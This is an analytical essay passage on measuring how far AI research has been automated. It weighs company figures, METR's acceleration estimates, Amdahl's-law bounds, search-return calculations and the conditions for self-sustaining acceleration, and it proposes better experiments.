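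Another measure is the amount of code produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its programs in May 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite the same page for a roughly eightfold rise since 2024 in lines of code merged per engineer per day. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck.

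Anthropic also tested research judgment by asking whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers had. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% of cases, and models from 2025 did so in about half. But The Decoder reports that the test used 129 cases in which the researchers had taken a detour. Their choices were already known to be poor, so another person might also have improved on them. The result is therefore better evidence that the models have improved than that they match researchers.

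OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at public prices, and agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That ratio counts running time, whether or not the work was useful.

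OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition of the intern, so people probably step in on a larger share of the longest tasks. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

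### Which part of the search the figures cover

The share of tasks or code that AI produces doesn't show which part of the search it has taken over. OpenAI's page comes closest to showing this, because it sorts the agents' output into six phases of AI research, using a list that also comes from Epoch AI. Five of the phases correspond roughly to the four parts of a search, and the sixth is communication.

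| Part of the search | Phases | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the search space | Decide | People set research priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Proposing candidates | Design | Agent use has grown, as in every phase |
| Running trials | Build, run | Code was the largest category in January, and the monitoring of runs has since grown notably |
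| Selecting | Analyse, decide | People judge which ideas and results to pursue |

Automation has therefore gone furthest in running trials. The output figures may understate the agents' part in planning, though, because a decision that redirects weeks of work, such as which project to drop, can take only one sentence.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Moving from the intern to the researcher would thus mean automating a different part of the search, so a rising success rate on well-defined tasks is weak evidence that the automated researcher is close.

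An outside test found a similar division. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Still, the study shows that agents can complete all the engineering without producing research that experts accept, and counting code or completed tasks would not reveal this difference.

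The figures also have an unclear baseline, because programs were doing part of this work long before language models could. In 2017, people set up the study that retuned the LSTM, but Google Vizier proposed the settings. If Claude now sets up such a study, the index can count a new AI-led task even though a program already proposed all the settings. The rise from under 1% to 26% measures the spread of one kind of automation, and total automation in February was certainly above 1%.

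Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose an agent reads about a short convolution in a paper and spends 50 trials fitting it to a new network. The gain depends entirely on both the paper, which supplied the idea, and the trials, which made it work in that network. A test that removes one contribution at a time would therefore assign 100% of the credit to each. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, but any such share depends on a rule for dividing joint work. Squared ReLU, which has both human and automated origins, would need a particularly careful rule.

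### How much a 26% share could speed up research

The effect of partial automation on total speed follows Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the working time becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 26% of working time fell to zero, *s* would be infinite, but the overall speed-up would be $1/(1 - 0.26)$, or about 1.35, because the other 74% would remain.

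This bound doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's index, which classifies tasks by who does most of the work. A task's level doesn't show how long a person would have needed for it, so the index isn't a share of time. At level 4, people still write the instruction and supervise, so their time doesn't fall to zero. Training runs also take time, and automating the work around them doesn't shorten them.

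The bound also leaves out the help that Claude gives at level 3. Treating the shares as time after all illustrates the effect. If the 26% took no time, the 64% at level 3 went twice as fast and the remaining 10% stayed the same, the speed-up would be $1/(0.10 + 0.32)$, or about 2.4. If the level-3 work went only 1.3 times as fast, it would be about 1.7. The same index is therefore compatible with very different speed-ups, and most of the difference comes from work that Claude doesn't lead.

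### Outside estimates of the actual speed-up

Anthropic also has a more direct test, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In November 2026 METR published two assessments based on extensive access to the company's private data. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

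The main estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration.

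When the pace of AI research doubles, AI alone has doubled it only if AI accounts for the entire increase. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would have been 1.4, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.4, or about 1.43. The earlier period also isn't an AI-free baseline, because researchers were already using AI tools by then.

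The estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to thezvi, public models alone can support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its earlier pace. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

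Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What ten times as many trials would bring

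Faster research may mean more trials, but the value of more trials depends on the search. If the true gains of candidate designs follow a normal distribution, the formula used earlier for the winner's curse puts the expected best of 100 at 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the expected best of 1,000 at 3.24. Ten times as many trials therefore increase the expected gain by only 29%, even if every measurement is perfect. If seed noise is as large as the spread of true gains, the same increase in trials raises the expected true gain of the apparent winner from about 1.8 to 2.3 standard deviations.

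The result changes if a team splits the same 1,000 trials into ten rounds of 100 and starts each round from the last winner. If every round offers the same spread of new gains and the gains add up, the total gain is 25.1 standard deviations. Even if the spread halves after each round, the total is about 5.0. So automation that shortens each round can achieve more than automation that only makes one round larger. But gains often don't add up, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they reversed several transformer improvements together.

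The calculation also fails when large gains are rare. If one candidate in a thousand is a breakthrough, 100 trials have a 9.5% chance of including one and 1,000 trials have a 63% chance. The transformer's large share of the measured gain in efficiency suggests such rare successes matter, although one case is weak evidence of how often they occur. A search can benefit from them only if its space contains them and its small tests don't reject them.

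### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If better AI speeds up AI research, and that research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating without additional people or computing. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and work out how strong the feedback loop would have to be to produce it. They show that automating all research wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI improves. Cunningham works at METR, which supported the study.

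They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their simplified model, the condition for acceleration is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which training efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort when the model is one ECI point better. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of training efficiency rises by 1.

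Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, because estimates suggest that efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. Past data on computing and ECI scores give about 6.5 for the last term, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then becomes $\varepsilon_{R,C} > 1/6.5$, or about 0.15. This means an additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%, which is enough to produce roughly one more point.

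They estimate the current figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

If each point were worth 15%, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and that total research has gained less than engineers' tasks have. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the value of each point, and they expect that value to be rising.

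The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on the scale of training and how much of the process the estimates cover. At 10 times a year, *r* would be $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If the logarithmic growth rate of effort were twice what they assume, the threshold would double to about 31%. The calculation is more useful for choosing what to measure than for deciding whether the loop is already strong enough.

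The loop could also be strong for one kind of research and weak for another. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the computing costs of two necessary processes add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes and *A* is the total. If the two start out equal and AI makes the second one almost free, total efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the first process. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures, which are harder to verify. The NanoGPT results may therefore give too favourable a picture of architecture research as a whole.

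### Whether computing or ideas limit progress

The strength of the loop depends partly on whether more ideas are useful without more computing to test them. Suppose research effort *R* combines human and AI labour *L* with experimental computing *E*. Two simple formulas describe opposite views:

$$R = L^{1/3}E^{2/3} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \min(L, E)$$

With the first formula, labour can partly replace computing, and ten times as much labour multiplies effort by about 2.2. The exponent of one third is illustrative, but it matches an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for researchers' salaries as a share of training costs. With the second formula, more labour does not increase effort once computing runs short.

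There is some evidence that computing is the tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues for the estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has grown 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. If computing stopped growing, some new methods would therefore have little effect until it grew again. More evidence comes from OpenAI, where new security rules in August cut the processors allocated to Astra-class training experiments by 59.2% in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the lost allocation. The researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for processors, though these may have been less valuable.

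The acceleration itself is the evidence on the other side. According to thezvi, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August as agent use grew. It says its computing power had also grown significantly, and it expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate directly how well labour can replace computing power from changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

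If research is treated as a search, better proposals can replace a great deal of testing, so ideas and computing aren't entirely separate limits. Going from 100 to 1,000 trials raises the expected best result by 0.73 standard deviations. A researcher or agent whose proposals are better by that amount on average gets the same benefit from 100 trials, with a tenth of the computing. More proposals of the same quality only add to the number waiting to be tested. Counts of agents, code or experiments don't show whether proposals have become better or only more numerous.

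In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines computing power with better methods, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These are different questions, since such a system could exist without tripling the growth rate of effective computing.

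### Measuring results instead of work

OpenAI has also proposed a measure of results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should compare how well their models predict held-out text after pretraining. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. This measure doesn't require dividing credit between people and programs, but it also can't show how much of the improvement AI caused, because larger training runs lower perplexity too.

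Comparisons between companies would be difficult. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the tokenizer and training data, and that the measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. The NanoGPT contest avoids part of the comparison problem by requiring everyone to use the same tokens. The 2026 test of sigmoid attention showed that pretraining loss can also fail to reveal a bad architecture.

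### Better tests

Most of the available evidence depends on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes existing evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing, rather than labour. Time records would make Amdahl's law usable. The capital share would be harder to interpret, because it also rises when a company buys more processors.

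Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and computing, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If managers expected a 10% gain from doubling either one but 100% from doubling both, their answers would imply that the two are strong complements and that adding AI labour without more computing would achieve little. Surveys would be weaker evidence than the experiment, since managers may misjudge a situation they have never been in.

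A fair comparison between people and agents, which Safdar and Saadeldin's study lacked, would give both the same starting network, papers, time and computing. The budget should include the computing that runs the agents themselves, which can be large. OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 worth of it a day at public prices, enough to pay for 200 to 400 GPU-hours at $1.50 to $3 each. The median paper on large general-purpose models used four GPUs, which provide only 96 GPU-hours a day. The $600 probably exceeds OpenAI's own cost, but leaving out the computing that runs the agents could still give them several times the resources of the people.

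Both sides should then submit a few designs, fixed in advance, for retraining with new seeds and at several larger scales. To avoid the winner's curse, the score would be the gain that remains after retraining, not the best result from the search.

The most informative experiment would have agents take over one part of the search at a time. People would do all four parts in one group, agents would do all four in another, and in four more groups agents would take over only the search space, the proposals, the trials or the selection. If handing over the trials brought a large gain but handing over the selection lowered the quality of the surviving designs, a company could automate much of its engineering and still depend on its researchers' judgment. If agents did better with all four parts than the separate results predicted, the benefit of automating one part would depend on which others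 were automated. For example, running ten times as many trials helps little if people have to read every result, but could help a great deal if agents can also select reliably.
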